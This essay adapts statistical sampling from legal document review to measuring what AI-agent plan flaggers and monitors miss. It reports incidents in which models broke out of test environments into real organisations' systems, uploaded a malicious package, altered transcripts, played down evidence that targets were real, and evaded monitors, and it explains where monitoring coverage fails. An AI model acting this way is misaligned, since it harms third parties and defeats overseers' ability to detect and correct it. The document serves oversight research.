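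A party could make its review look more complete than it was without tampering with the software. It could choose narrow search terms and measure recall only on the documents those terms returned, as the defendants in *Diisocyanates* proposed to do. It could instruct reviewers to read the requests narrowly and give the validation sample to an expert with the same instructions. If it reports only elusion, it could add irrelevant email to the null set, which would lower the rate, as Deal Genius did, apparently for convenience. These choices all have innocent explanations, so it is hard for a judge to tell a dishonest review from a careless one.

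None of these rulings found that a party had rigged its TAR review, but they are not a good measure of how often it happens, since a successful attempt would leave little for anyone to complain about. Lawyers also have reasons not to try, because they risk sanctions and their reputations, and a hidden email can surface later from someone else's files.

The most useful safeguards work whether the party is dishonest or only careless. In blind coding, an expert judges documents without seeing the earlier decisions, and so cannot protect them. This does not correct a narrow view of relevance that the expert shares with the reviewers. Letting the other side read the rejected documents in the sample, as the court did in the Uber passenger cases, can reveal that view. Agreeing on the sampling plan before the review starts keeps a party from choosing the measure that makes its result look best.

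Criminal cases raise the same problem with higher stakes. Under *Brady v. Maryland*, a 1963 Supreme Court decision, prosecutors must disclose important evidence that favours the defendant. If a prosecutor's office searches millions of seized emails with software trained on documents that help prove guilt, the software may rank emails that suggest innocence near the bottom, because they don't resemble its training examples. An estimate of 80% recall for incriminating documents would not show how many emails suggesting innocence the software missed, so the office would have to sample the unread emails separately for evidence that helps the defence.

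## Sampling the AI plans that a flagger passed

The sampling procedures in these rulings would work on any large collection that software has sorted and nobody has read, and AI agents can produce one. An agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task by running commands, editing files or sending messages. In the arrangement considered here, it must first write a plan listing the steps it proposes to take. A flagger, which can be a set of rules or a second model, gives each plan a risk score and holds back those above a cutoff. A person reads each flagged plan and either stops or clears it. The agent carries out the rest without anyone reading them.

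Suppose a company asks an agent to free up space on a server. The agent proposes to "clear out the oldest folder in the archive", and that folder holds the only backup of the customer database. A flagger trained on plans that delete databases might pass this plan because it doesn't mention a database, just as the engineer's email about squealing doesn't mention brakes.

Each part of a legal review has a counterpart here.

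| Legal review | Screening of AI plans |
|---|---|
| Document collection | All plans the agents wrote in a set period |
| Request for documents | Written definition of a risky plan |
| Responsive document | Risky plan |
| Search terms applied before the review | Rules that exempt some plans from the flagger, such as plans that only read files |
| Ranking software and its cutoff | Flagger and its cutoff |
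| Documents read and coded responsive | Flagged plans that a person stopped |
| Documents read and coded not responsive | Flagged plans that a person cleared |
| Unreviewed set | Unflagged plans |
| Elusion | Share of unflagged plans that are risky |
| End-to-end recall | Share of all risky plans that a person stopped |

Flagged plans that a reviewer has cleared may include dangerous ones, though they are easy to leave out of the sample because someone has already read them. In the Redgrave review, lawyers had read and rejected 24 of the 26 responsive documents in the expert's sample that the review had missed. Someone who reads flagged plans all day, nearly all of them harmless, could clear a dangerous one in the same way. Plans differ from documents in important respects, but the same arithmetic can be used to estimate how many were missed.

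### A checking procedure

A team that wanted to know what its flagger and its reviewers had missed could adapt the layered sampling from the legal cases:

1. The team writes a definition of a risky plan, with borderline examples, and keeps it fixed for the period it is checking.
2. It saves every plan from that period and sorts the plans into layers: stopped, cleared, unflagged and, if there are any, exempt from the flagger.
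3. It draws a random sample from each layer. The sizes Grossman and Cormack suggest for documents are a reasonable start: 400 from each layer that people have read and 1,600 from each that they have not.
4. It shuffles the samples together and gives them to an expert. The expert sees each plan and the task behind it, but not the flagger's score, the earlier decision or what happened when the agent acted.
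5. It estimates the number of risky plans in each layer and calculates end-to-end recall, with a lower bound.
6. It reports the recall estimate, the lower bound, the counts from every layer, the definition, and every sample it drew, including any that gave a bad result.

The definition of a risky plan comes first because changing it changes the measured rate. Online platforms have seen this when sampling their content to measure how much rule-breaking material their filters missed. YouTube tightened its rules on gambling content in early 2025, and its measured rate of rule-breaking views rose slightly, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement*. Instagram's measured rate of views of nudity and sexual activity seemed to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, but Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes this to better training for the people who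 label the samples. If a team has to change its definition of a risky plan, it can relabel its old samples under the new one to keep the figures comparable.

A reader's understanding of the definition can also drift. Harbison and colleagues found that barristers sometimes came to associate certain words with relevance, usually wrongly, even though their briefing notes gave the correct criterion. Each barrister also reviewed 10% of a partner's documents, which let the team catch this quickly. Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes a similar check on samples of content that Meta has removed, in which two people may label the same item and a third decides if they disagree.

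The team can mix unflagged plans into the ordinary queue of flagged ones, as Cormack and colleagues do with documents, so that the expert can't guess which plans the flagger passed. Reporting every sample matters because Lewis and colleagues showed that a team that repeats a check until it passes will overstate recall.

The report should not rely on accuracy, the share of all plans that the flagger sorted correctly. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation, but doesn't say how to measure either. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, argue that platforms should report precision and recall. They ran a simple keyword filter on 1.7 million online comments, about 100,000 of them toxic. The filter was nearly 95% accurate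 but caught only 33% of the toxic comments. Accuracy is even less useful for plans if risky plans are rarer than toxic comments were in that study. If 500 plans in a million were risky, a flagger that never flagged anything would be 99.95% accurate.

### A million plans

In an invented example, agents write 1,000,000 plans in a month. The flagger marks 10,000 of them. Reviewers stop 400 of those as risky and clear the other 9,600. An expert then reads a random 1,500 of the 990,000 unflagged plans and finds nothing risky.

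By the rule of three, up to 0.2% of the unflagged plans, or about 2,000, could still be risky. Recall could therefore be as low as 400 ÷ 2,400, or 17%, although the best estimate from the same sample is 100%.

We learn so little from the sample because risky plans are so rare. If the flagger had missed 600 risky plans, for a recall of 40%, a sample of 1,500 would still contain none of them about two times in five. A single risky plan in the sample would represent 660 others like it and lower estimated recall from 100% to 38%.

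To show that recall is at least 80%, the team has to rule out that the flagger missed more than 100 risky plans. That means reading a sample of about 30,000 unflagged plans and finding none that are risky. If people read plans as fast as they read documents, about 25 an hour, this takes 1,200 hours.

Even then, a flagger with a recall of exactly 80% would almost always fail the test, because it would have missed 100 plans and a sample of 30,000 would contain about three of them on average. A flagger that missed only 23, for a recall of 95%, would pass about half the time. A sample of 30,000 therefore suits only a nearly perfect flagger. A merely good one needs a larger sample and a test that allows a few bad results.

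So far the example has assumed that reviewers cleared the right plans. Suppose the expert also reads 400 of the 9,600 cleared plans and finds four that someone should have stopped. At that rate reviewers wrongly cleared 96 plans, and estimated recall is 400 ÷ 496, or 81%. The true number of wrongly cleared plans could be as high as 244. If the team allows for that along with the most it could have missed among the unflagged plans, the lower bound on end-to-end recall is 13%. (This is a little stricter than the earlier calculation, since the 5% risk of error has to cover two layers.)

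A clean sample of 30,000 unflagged plans would raise that bound only to 52%, because rereading only 400 cleared plans can't rule out enough reviewers' mistakes. Rereading all 9,600 cleared plans would take less work than reading a sample that large.

### What online platforms do

Social media companies have the same problem on a larger scale, and several publish estimates. Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) defines prevalence as the share of all views that went to content that breaks the rules. To estimate it, the company takes a sample of content and labels how much of it breaks the rules. By 2021, over 97% of the hate speech Facebook removed had been found by its software before any user reported it, but Facebook (2021) conceded that this rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing".

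Published rates of rule-breaking content are low. Google's *Transparency Report* puts rule-breaking videos at 0.63–0.72% of YouTube views in the last quarter of 2017 and 0.08–0.09% in the last quarter of 2024. For the second quarter of 2026, Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives rates of 0.07–0.08% for nudity and sexual activity on Facebook and 0.20–0.21% for violent and graphic content. It also estimates that about 91% of the content Meta acted against on Facebook, and 92% on Instagram, broke the rules.

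A low prevalence, like a low elusion rate, does not show that the filters catch most violations. YouTube's rate could have fallen because its filters improved or because people uploaded fewer bad videos. Meta's two statistics cannot be combined to give recall, because prevalence counts views and the other figure counts pieces of content.

Wei and colleagues estimated recall for personal attacks in six Reddit communities. They labelled 400 comments still visible in each and compared the number of attacks left up with the number of comments that moderators had removed. In the politics community, 7% of visible comments were personal attacks and moderators had removed 0.77% of comments, so recall was at most about 10%. In the legal advice community, the figures were 1.5% and 7.65%, so recall was at most 84%. Both are upper limits because the researchers had to assume that every removed comment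 was a personal attack.

They needed only 400 labels per community because personal attacks were common. For rarer violations the cost rises quickly. They calculate that estimating a rate of 0.1% to within a fifth of its value takes about 96,000 random samples. The hypothetical flagger with 80% recall leaves a rate of 0.01%, and the same formula then gives about 960,000, nearly the whole unflagged pile. (Correcting for the fact that the pile is finite brings this down to about 490,000.)

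Platforms increasingly use language models for labelling. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026), written by Pinterest employees, describes a system that Pinterest has run daily for over a year. They estimate that each label costs about 95% less than one from human review, and their model came close to the human reviewers when both were scored against policy experts' labels. Pinterest labels 10,000 to 100,000 items a day for each type of violation, enough to detect changes of 5% to 6.5% in weekly averages.

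At that scale, reading 30,000 plans is no longer a serious obstacle, and the model's mistakes matter more than the size of the sample. If it wrongly marks one harmless plan in 1,000 as risky, it will raise about 30 false alarms in a sample of 30,000, which a person can check in an hour or two. Risky plans that the model fails to recognise are a harder problem. If it recognises only 60% of the kind of plan the flagger misses, a clean sample of 30,000 gives only as much evidence as a clean sample of 18,000 read without such misses, and the team can show a recall of 71% instead of 80%. If it misses the same kinds of plan as the flagger, it will also pass the plan to clear out the archive, and a clean sample gives no evidence about such plans.

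Dobi and colleagues found that inconsistent labels and changes in what people posted often moved their daily figures more than sampling error did. They write that a larger sample does not help in that situation. They keep an expert-labelled set of test items, send a random part of each day's sample to people, and repeat the tests when the content, the policy or the model changes.

### Sampling more heavily where the score is higher

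A team can also learn more from each label by making some items more likely to be sampled than others. At Pinterest, an item's chance of selection depends on its number of views multiplied by a risk score from the company's existing safety models. With the same number of labels, Dobi and colleagues found 6 to 11 times as many violations this way as they did when sampling by views alone.

If the team simply counted violations in the sample, uneven sampling would exaggerate their rate. The team therefore weights each sampled plan by the inverse of its chance of selection, as the AutoStop rule does with documents, so a plan with a one-in-a-thousand chance counts as a thousand plans. The estimate is then right on average even if the scores are poor, although poor scores make it less precise.

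Suppose the flagger stopped 400 risky plans and missed 100, and that 80 of those it missed are among the 10,000 unflagged plans with the highest scores. The team samples 1,000 of these and 500 of the other 980,000. It should find about eight risky plans in the first group, each representing 10, and almost certainly none in the second. If it finds eight, estimated recall is 400 ÷ 480, or 83%, close to the true 80%. A simple random sample of 1,500 unflagged plans could not come that close, because it would put recall at 100% if it found no risky plans and at most 38% if it found any.

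The worst case is worse than with the plain sample, though. If a sample of 500 from the 980,000 low-scored plans turns up no misses, there could still be about 5,900 missed plans among them, so recall could be as low as 6%, compared with 17% for the plain sample. The bound depends most on plans the flagger got badly wrong, and its scores don't help find those. If it gave the archive plan a score near zero, heavier sampling near the cutoff would never find it. A team that wants both a good estimate and a bound should therefore add the high-score sample to its random sample without making the random sample smaller.

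The method assumes that every plan has a known chance of selection above zero, so Pinterest adds a small constant to each score and gives new, unscored items a typical score. Finding even one risky plan among those with low scores can also change the estimate sharply. In the example, a single such plan in the sample of 500 would count as 1,960 and cut estimated recall from 83% to 16%. Dobi and colleagues report the same sensitivity to a few heavily weighted items.

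Wei and colleagues achieved a smaller reduction in labelling. They sorted comments into equal-sized groups by score, labelled 50 from each, and then concentrated further labels on the groups where the results varied most. This cut labelling by up to half in their simulations and by a calculated 15% to 42% on Reddit. They scored the comments with a classifier that had no part in the moderation. Using a second model would be a good idea for plans too, since it might give a high score to a plan that the flagger scored near zero.

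### Planting known risky plans

The team could write risky plans, mix them with the real ones, and count how many the flagger marks and how many the reviewers then stop. It would have to intercept the planted plans before any agent could carry them out. If the team plants only 14 plans and the reviewers stop them all, it can be 95% confident that they would stop at least 80% of such plans, by the same reasoning as the 14-document rule. If it plants 100 plans, of which the flagger marks 90 and the reviewers stop 80, end-to-end recall is 80%, with an interval from 71% to 87%. The test measures the losses from both the software and the people. In this example, the flagger missed 10 plans and the reviewers let through another 10.

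But the 14 documents in that rule were a random sample, while someone has to invent or copy the planted plans. If the team copies plans that reviewers stopped in the past, it is testing the flagger on what the flagger already catches. Suppose half of real risky plans are obvious and the flagger catches 95% of them, while the other half look routine and it catches 30% of those. Its real recall is about 63%, but a test with only obvious plans would give an estimate of 95%.

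Pinterest's test set for its labelling model has the same weakness, because the model's score on those items carries over to the day's sample only if the two are alike. Dobi and colleagues give a formula for correcting the measured rate by the model's known error rates, but they prefer to publish the uncorrected rate and watch the error rates over time. For rare events, a small mistake in the error rates can change the corrected figure a lot. If the flagger marks 1% of all plans and 0.96% of harmless ones, and catches 80% of risky ones, the formula gives about 500 risky plans in a million. If the team mistakenly used 0.9% instead of 0.96%, it would give about 1,260.

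Planted plans are better evidence that the flagger has a weakness than that it works well. If it passes ten versions of the archive plan, the team has found a weakness, whatever the true mix of plans. The team can also search for real plans that the flagger missed. Grossman and Cormack recommend searching the rejected documents for the kinds that software is likely to miss, and compare this to how auditors choose which entries to examine. A team could read every unflagged plan that touches a backup folder. This would not give an estimate of recall, but it might find a missed plan that a random sample of 1,500 had almost no chance of including.

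### Adding a second flagger

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and counting the marked fish in a second catch. The same calculation works with two flaggers. Suppose reviewers confirm 400 risky plans from the first flagger and 300 from the second, and 240 plans are in both groups. The first flagger therefore caught 240 of the second one's 300, or 80%. If it also caught 80% of all risky plans, there are 500 in total. The two flaggers together found 460 of them, so both missed the other 40.

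The calculation assumes that the flaggers' mistakes are independent, so that a plan missed by one is no more likely than any other to be missed by the other flagger. Suppose instead that 500 of 1,000 risky plans look so routine that neither flagger can recognise them. The first flagger catches 80% of the other 500 and the second catches 60%. The counts would again be 400, 300 and 240, and the team would report 80% recall, but the true figure would be 40%.

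Two language models trained on similar text will probably miss many of the same plans. A better pair would combine different methods, such as a model that reads the plan's wording and a rule that checks which files its steps would change. The rule would catch the archive plan if someone had listed the backup folder as protected. Some plans may still be hard for both, which would make the estimate of recall too high.

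The overlap puts an upper limit on the first flagger's recall without assuming independence. The first flagger caught 400 risky plans and the second found 60 more, so the first flagger's recall is at most 400 ÷ 460, or 87%.

Grossman and Cormack compare two document reviews with a design that also avoids the assumption. They sample 600 documents from each of four groups: those both reviews marked responsive, those only the first marked, those only the second marked, and those neither marked. An expert then codes all 2,400 blind. Applied to two flaggers of AI plans, this design would show which flagger is better and what each one misses, but a tight estimate of the risky plans both missed would again require reviewing many more plans. About 980,000 plans would be in the group that neither flagger marked, and even if a sample of 600 from that group contained no risky plans, the group could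 still contain up to about 4,900.

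## Where AI plans differ from legal documents

Sampling arithmetic works the same way on AI plans as on emails, but plans differ from emails in six ways that affect how much anyone can trust the result. Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic searched its own records and found that Claude had broken into real companies' computers.

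### Four incidents that a search found

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. Two days later Anthropic began reviewing its own cybersecurity tests, in which a model has to break into a made-up company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review covered 141,006 runs. In six of them, which made up three incidents, a model had gained access to the systems of real organisations. The models had been told in their prompts that there was no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it open.

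Anthropic learned of all six runs from this search, not from a flag at the time. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it had watched some high-risk tests as they ran, but had mostly run automated checks on a sample of transcripts afterwards. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything either.

In a longer assessment published in September 2026, Anthropic explained that it had relied on an AI agent to find the transcripts worth scanning, and that the agent had overlooked a set of them. Staff came across these in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and found a fourth incident, from January, among them. A lawyer would call this a collection failure, like leaving the engineer off the list of people whose email the party will search. The first search found three of the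 four incidents now known, so its recall was at most 75%.

Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million that contained signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Finding all four is weak evidence of high recall, because they were the ones Anthropic already knew how to find, not a random sample of all such incidents. Even if they had been a random sample, the reasoning behind the 14-document rule would show only that recall was at least 47%.

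An elusion sample of the other 472 million transcripts would not have depended on that knowledge, but it would have needed to be very large. Finding no missed transcripts in a sample of 1,500 would still have been consistent with about 940,000 among the 472 million.

### Agents that suspect a test

Sampling an old email cannot change its contents. The engineer who wrote "say nothing to Dave yet" may have been careful about what to put in writing, but could not have reacted to a lawyer's review years later. But an AI agent may write differently when it suspects that someone is testing it.

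The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. The model was right, but the figure does not show that this suspicion changed its behaviour, or how often it suspects a test during ordinary work.

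The finding matters most for planted plans. Risky plans that an agent writes in a staged task may not resemble those it would write in earnest. If a person writes them instead, the agent's suspicion that the task is staged no longer matters, but the plans may still be unrealistic. In *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor that OpenAI had formerly used and got miss rates from 0.5% to 23%, depending only on how they produced the test cases.

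A model that suspects a situation is fake is not always more careful. When Anthropic simulated the conditions of the incidents, Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, and in all of those runs its reasoning treated some part of the situation as fake. But Mythos 5 admitted possible harm more readily when the researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers. A staged test could therefore make an agent look either more or less dangerous than it is.

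The best reply is to use a random sample of real plans. The team draws it after the agents have finished writing, so no agent can single out the sampled plans for special care. An agent that always suspects a test would not spoil the sample either, because it should write in much the same way at work as in a test.

That reply assumes that the record is genuine. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, recounts METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, in which METR found that agents had altered about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The changes were all small, but METR could not rule out more skillful ones that it had missed. Lawyers do not face this problem, because emails cannot edit themselves. A team that samples plans should keep its own log of what agents wrote and did, somewhere the agents cannot change it, and compare the plans with the logged actions.

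Another way around the problem is to examine what a model computes instead of what it writes. Anthropic has tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, and it bases some of its monitors on them. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that the company's interpretability team wants such tools because models now do more of their thinking without writing it down. The team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, so the plan and the log are still the main evidence.

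### Readers who do not see the danger

A lawyer who knows the case can usually tell whether an email concerns brakes, but a reader judging an AI agent's plan has to predict what will happen if the agent carries it out. For example, "Clear out the oldest folder in the archive" looks routine to anyone who doesn't know that the folder holds the only backup. The reference standard for plans may therefore be even less reliable than the one for documents.

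Anthropic's analysis of its own incidents shows how hard the judgment can be. In July it described them as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, largely because the models had written in their reasoning that the targets were part of a simulation. It withdrew that view in September after a more thorough analysis. It concluded that the models had played down strong evidence that the targets were real, and that it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based on what the model wrote. Anthropic's reviewers had complete transcripts and knew that something had gone wrong. Someone who spends two minutes reviewing a plan has much less information and doesn't know the outcome.

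Software can make the same mistake. In one incident, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Anthropic replayed the incident through the kind of monitor it uses on its own staff's agents, and the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. When the researchers removed the model's written reasoning and left the actions, it flagged about 50%. The expert in the Redgrave study, who changed ten of his decisions after reading an AI's reasons, may have been influenced in the same way.

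This suggests that whoever codes a sample of plans should first judge the proposed steps without seeing the agent's justification. But the justification can also help. In the incident involving an unreleased research model, the monitor would probably have caught nothing if the model had not remarked on the harm it had done. The reviewer could record one decision before reading the justification and another afterwards, and the team could report both.

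Published tests of monitors often use cases people have already recognised. AISI built a monitor to detect cheating in its tests of models and estimated the monitor's miss rate on examples staff had found by hand. AISI describes the resulting counts of cheating as lower bounds. This kind of test cannot measure how often the monitor misses cheating that staff would also miss.

The best answer to this difficulty is that plans have consequences that people may notice. A wrongly rejected email looks no different a year later, but if an agent deletes the only backup, someone will notice when they need it. The team can then correct the plan's label and look for similar plans. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's full report, describes an example from inside Anthropic. An agent running outside the monitoring system deleted a large number of jobs on a computing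 cluster, and was discovered only because of the deletion. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but cannot confirm this, because no monitoring record exists.

Consequences lead to a mistake being corrected only if somebody notices it. The two organisations that had not detected Claude in their systems would not have provided any correction.

### When one miss outweighs the rest

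Recall gives every missed plan the same weight. In the earlier example, reviewers stopped 400 risky plans and the flagger missed 100, for a recall of 80%. Suppose one of the 100 destroys the customer database and does as much harm as 500 ordinary risky plans. If each ordinary risky plan counts as one unit of harm, the team prevented 400 of 999 units, or about 40%.

Lawyers face this problem too, because a single email can decide a case. Roitblat therefore checked whether missed documents covered new topics, and the *Broiler Chicken* order required parties to examine what they had missed. Unlike an email, which can only reveal harm, an AI plan can cause it.

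Random sampling is poor at finding such cases. A random 1,500 of Anthropic's 141,006 test runs would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six that broke into real systems. For a 95% chance, the company would have had to read about 55,000 runs. The runs in the incidents also involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work each, so nobody could read their transcripts as quickly as emails.

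A developer can instead look harder where harm seems more likely. According to the blog post on its August risk report, Anthropic ran monitoring software on very different shares of its internal traffic:

| Internal traffic | Share monitored |
|---|---|
| Model reasoning in common agent set-ups | All |
| Other model reasoning involving tools | 5% |
| High-impact actions by common coding agents | 25% |
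| Other traffic involving tools | 0.2% |
| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently |

According to the blog post, the cybersecurity incidents behind Anthropic's higher risk rating all happened in traffic sampled at 0.2%. The chance of flagging an action is the share of actions sampled times the share of those the monitor flags, just as recall multiplies when search terms are applied before TAR. If the sampling picks single actions at random, it picks about two from a run of 1,000. The chance of any alert about the run is then about 2% if the monitor flags 1% of the actions it sees, and 63% if it flags half of them. Anthropic has since extended this monitoring to nearly all its internal use of agents.

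A better way to handle the worst plans than sampling is for a team to list the actions that nobody could undo, such as deleting backups, moving money or publishing software, and have someone read every plan that includes one. The team can then report recall for those plans separately. The list will cover only the dangers its writers thought of, so the team still needs a random sample of everything else.

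The unit of sampling also matters, since several plans that look harmless individually can add up to something harmful. Similarly, Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days because a hacking campaign may be visible only across many requests. Just as lawyers usually review an email together with its attachments, a team could sample whole tasks instead of single plans.

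### How long an estimate lasts

Developers replace their models several times a year, and a flagger that works well on one model may work badly on the next. When Anthropic replayed three of its incidents, it also tested auto mode, a classifier in its coding product that can deny an action before it runs. Neither auto mode nor the monitor was running during the original incidents.

| Model in the incident | Actions auto mode would have denied | Actions the later monitor flagged |
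|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 66% | About 1% |
| Opus 4.7 | 55% | About 50% during the attack |
| Unreleased research model | 7% | Share not given, but it would have flagged the incident |

A team that tested the monitor only on Opus 4.7 would have badly overestimated the monitor's performance on Mythos 5. The incidents also involved different tasks, so the table doesn't show how much of the difference came from the model and how much from the tasks. A team whose agents take on new tasks faces a change of model and a change of task at once.

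Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the paper behind AISI's December findings, that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected. In one simulated test, the monitor saw only the agent's actions, not its reasoning. Mythos 5.2 left the weakest test environment without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, against less than 15% for earlier models, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so it left without setting off an alarm in about 16% of all runs. AISI also tested a version with its safeguards switched off.

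A newer model can also produce fewer risky plans. In Anthropic's recreated scenario, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in 33% of runs, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. A flagger with the same recall would then let fewer risky plans through.

An estimate for a finished month stays valid because it describes a fixed set of plans, just as an elusion estimate describes a fixed set of documents. But it may not apply to the next month, because those plans may be different. The same problem occurs in a milder form in lawsuits when new documents arrive during a case, and the usual solution is to draw another sample.

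A team could read, say, 50 randomly chosen unflagged plans every day and restart the count whenever the model, the flagger or the type of work changes. But the team would have the least evidence just after a new model arrived. After one week it would have read 350 plans, and even if none was risky, up to 0.86% of the unflagged plans could be, or about 8,500 in a month with 990,000 unflagged plans. The team can also run planted plans on the first day, which can quickly show that the flagger has become worse, though not that it still works.

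### Reading a plan after the agent has carried it out

A lawyer who finds a responsive document in an elusion sample can still hand it over, usually with little harm done. By the time a reader finds a risky plan in a sample of unflagged ones, the agent may have carried it out weeks earlier. Anthropic found its first three incidents in July, and the earliest dated from April. The fourth took place in January and came to light in August.

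Even a daily check can be too slow. The malicious package that Mythos 5 uploaded was available for about an hour before the library's security systems removed it. In that time, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure.

The team could hold each sampled plan until someone has read it. In the example with a million plans a month, reading 50 a day would take about two hours if plans take as long to read as emails, and would give a sample of 1,500 by the end of the month. The sample would help estimate how many risky plans the flagger missed, but holding the sampled plans would stop only about 0.15% of those.

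Prevention has to come from software that checks every action before it happens. Anthropic now has a classifier for its tests that blocks an action if the model seems to be trying to escape the test environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet, then ends the task and alerts a person. The company found that its blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour in the incidents. But it built them after the incidents, so the test used cases they were designed to catch. Planting copies of plans that reviewers have already stopped has the same weakness.

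A monitor also has to be running to raise an alert. Henry quotes OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face break-in as saying that the company's current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day beforehand, but that system was not running at the time.

Reading plans late is still worthwhile because it can reveal a kind of plan that the blocking software does not recognise, and the team can then search for others like it. It also lets a company warn the people affected. Anthropic contacted the three organisations four days after it began its review, and two of them would not otherwise have known.

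### Who asks for the numbers

A requesting party in a lawsuit has good reason to doubt the other side's recall estimate and can challenge it before a judge. Even so, the subscribers in *Schulte* could not get an elusion rate. A company that measures its own flagger has the same incentive as a producing party to report a flattering figure, and usually no opposing party to challenge it.

*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a research summary from the Centre for the Governance of AI, reviews what developers have published about software that checks agents' work after the fact. To its authors' knowledge, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published anything, and the summary concludes that outsiders could not judge the overall effectiveness of either company's system.

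Anthropic creates transcripts that contain harmful actions and reports how often its monitors flag them. Later filters can discard a flagged transcript before any person sees it, and Anthropic does not report how many reach a person. This is like reporting recall for the TAR stage alone, which Francis called plainly unreasonable in *Diisocyanates*. Anthropic made a related correction in the changelog of its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which says that an adversarial test of the monitoring had covered one key component and not the full system.

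OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently. According to the research summary, this means little if employees notice only obvious cases. The fish-counting calculation from the previous section has the same problem when the second catch contains only the fish that are easiest to catch.

Neither figure comes from reading runs the monitors didn't flag. At Anthropic, the monitors and a second filter select about 50 runs a week for human review. At OpenAI, monitors cover more than 99.9% of internal coding traffic, but IT Brief UK reports that only interactions that look problematic reach a person. If Anthropic's reviewers also read 50 randomly chosen unflagged runs a week for a year and found none harmful, they could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.12% of unflagged runs were harmful. That would not be a strong guarantee at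 this scale, but it would be based on real runs.

The strongest reply is that developers have published embarrassing facts without an opponent to force them. Anthropic's August report disclosed that contractors had used its models for eleven months with the biological weapons filters switched off, over about 133 million exchanges. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that the company raised its February risk assessment from "very low" to "low" because the earlier report had not considered the contractors' platforms. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits the company with revealing a lot that it did not have to, on the assumption that it is not leaving out the worst.

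An opposing party would not have to assume that, and it might have asked in February which systems the report covered. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has conceded that in the company's long reports "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes the line from an essay in which Amodei argues for placing outside evaluators inside AI companies.

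Some outsiders already have access. METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, including the passages withheld from the public, and judged the omissions justified on balance. Its 2026 agreement with Anthropic runs for at least eight weeks and covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR and the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) propose in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* that independent evaluators work inside a developer and test specific claims. The evaluators would start by testing whether the developer's monitors cover every internal use and whether they would detect an agent acting outside the developer's control. Their organisation, Apollo Research, has announced a pilot with OpenAI.

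These evaluators resemble a special master more than an opposing party, except that no judge appointed them and the developer agrees to the terms. That limits what they can insist on, but for measuring misses, having access matters more than being an adversary. The Centre for the Governance of AI summary makes five recommendations, including that companies report how many test transcripts reach human review and how long detection takes. None of the five is to randomly sample real runs that the monitors passed. An outside evaluator with access to the transcripts could draw that sample and read it without seeing the monitors' scores, much as the passengers' reviewers did with the documents Uber had rejected.
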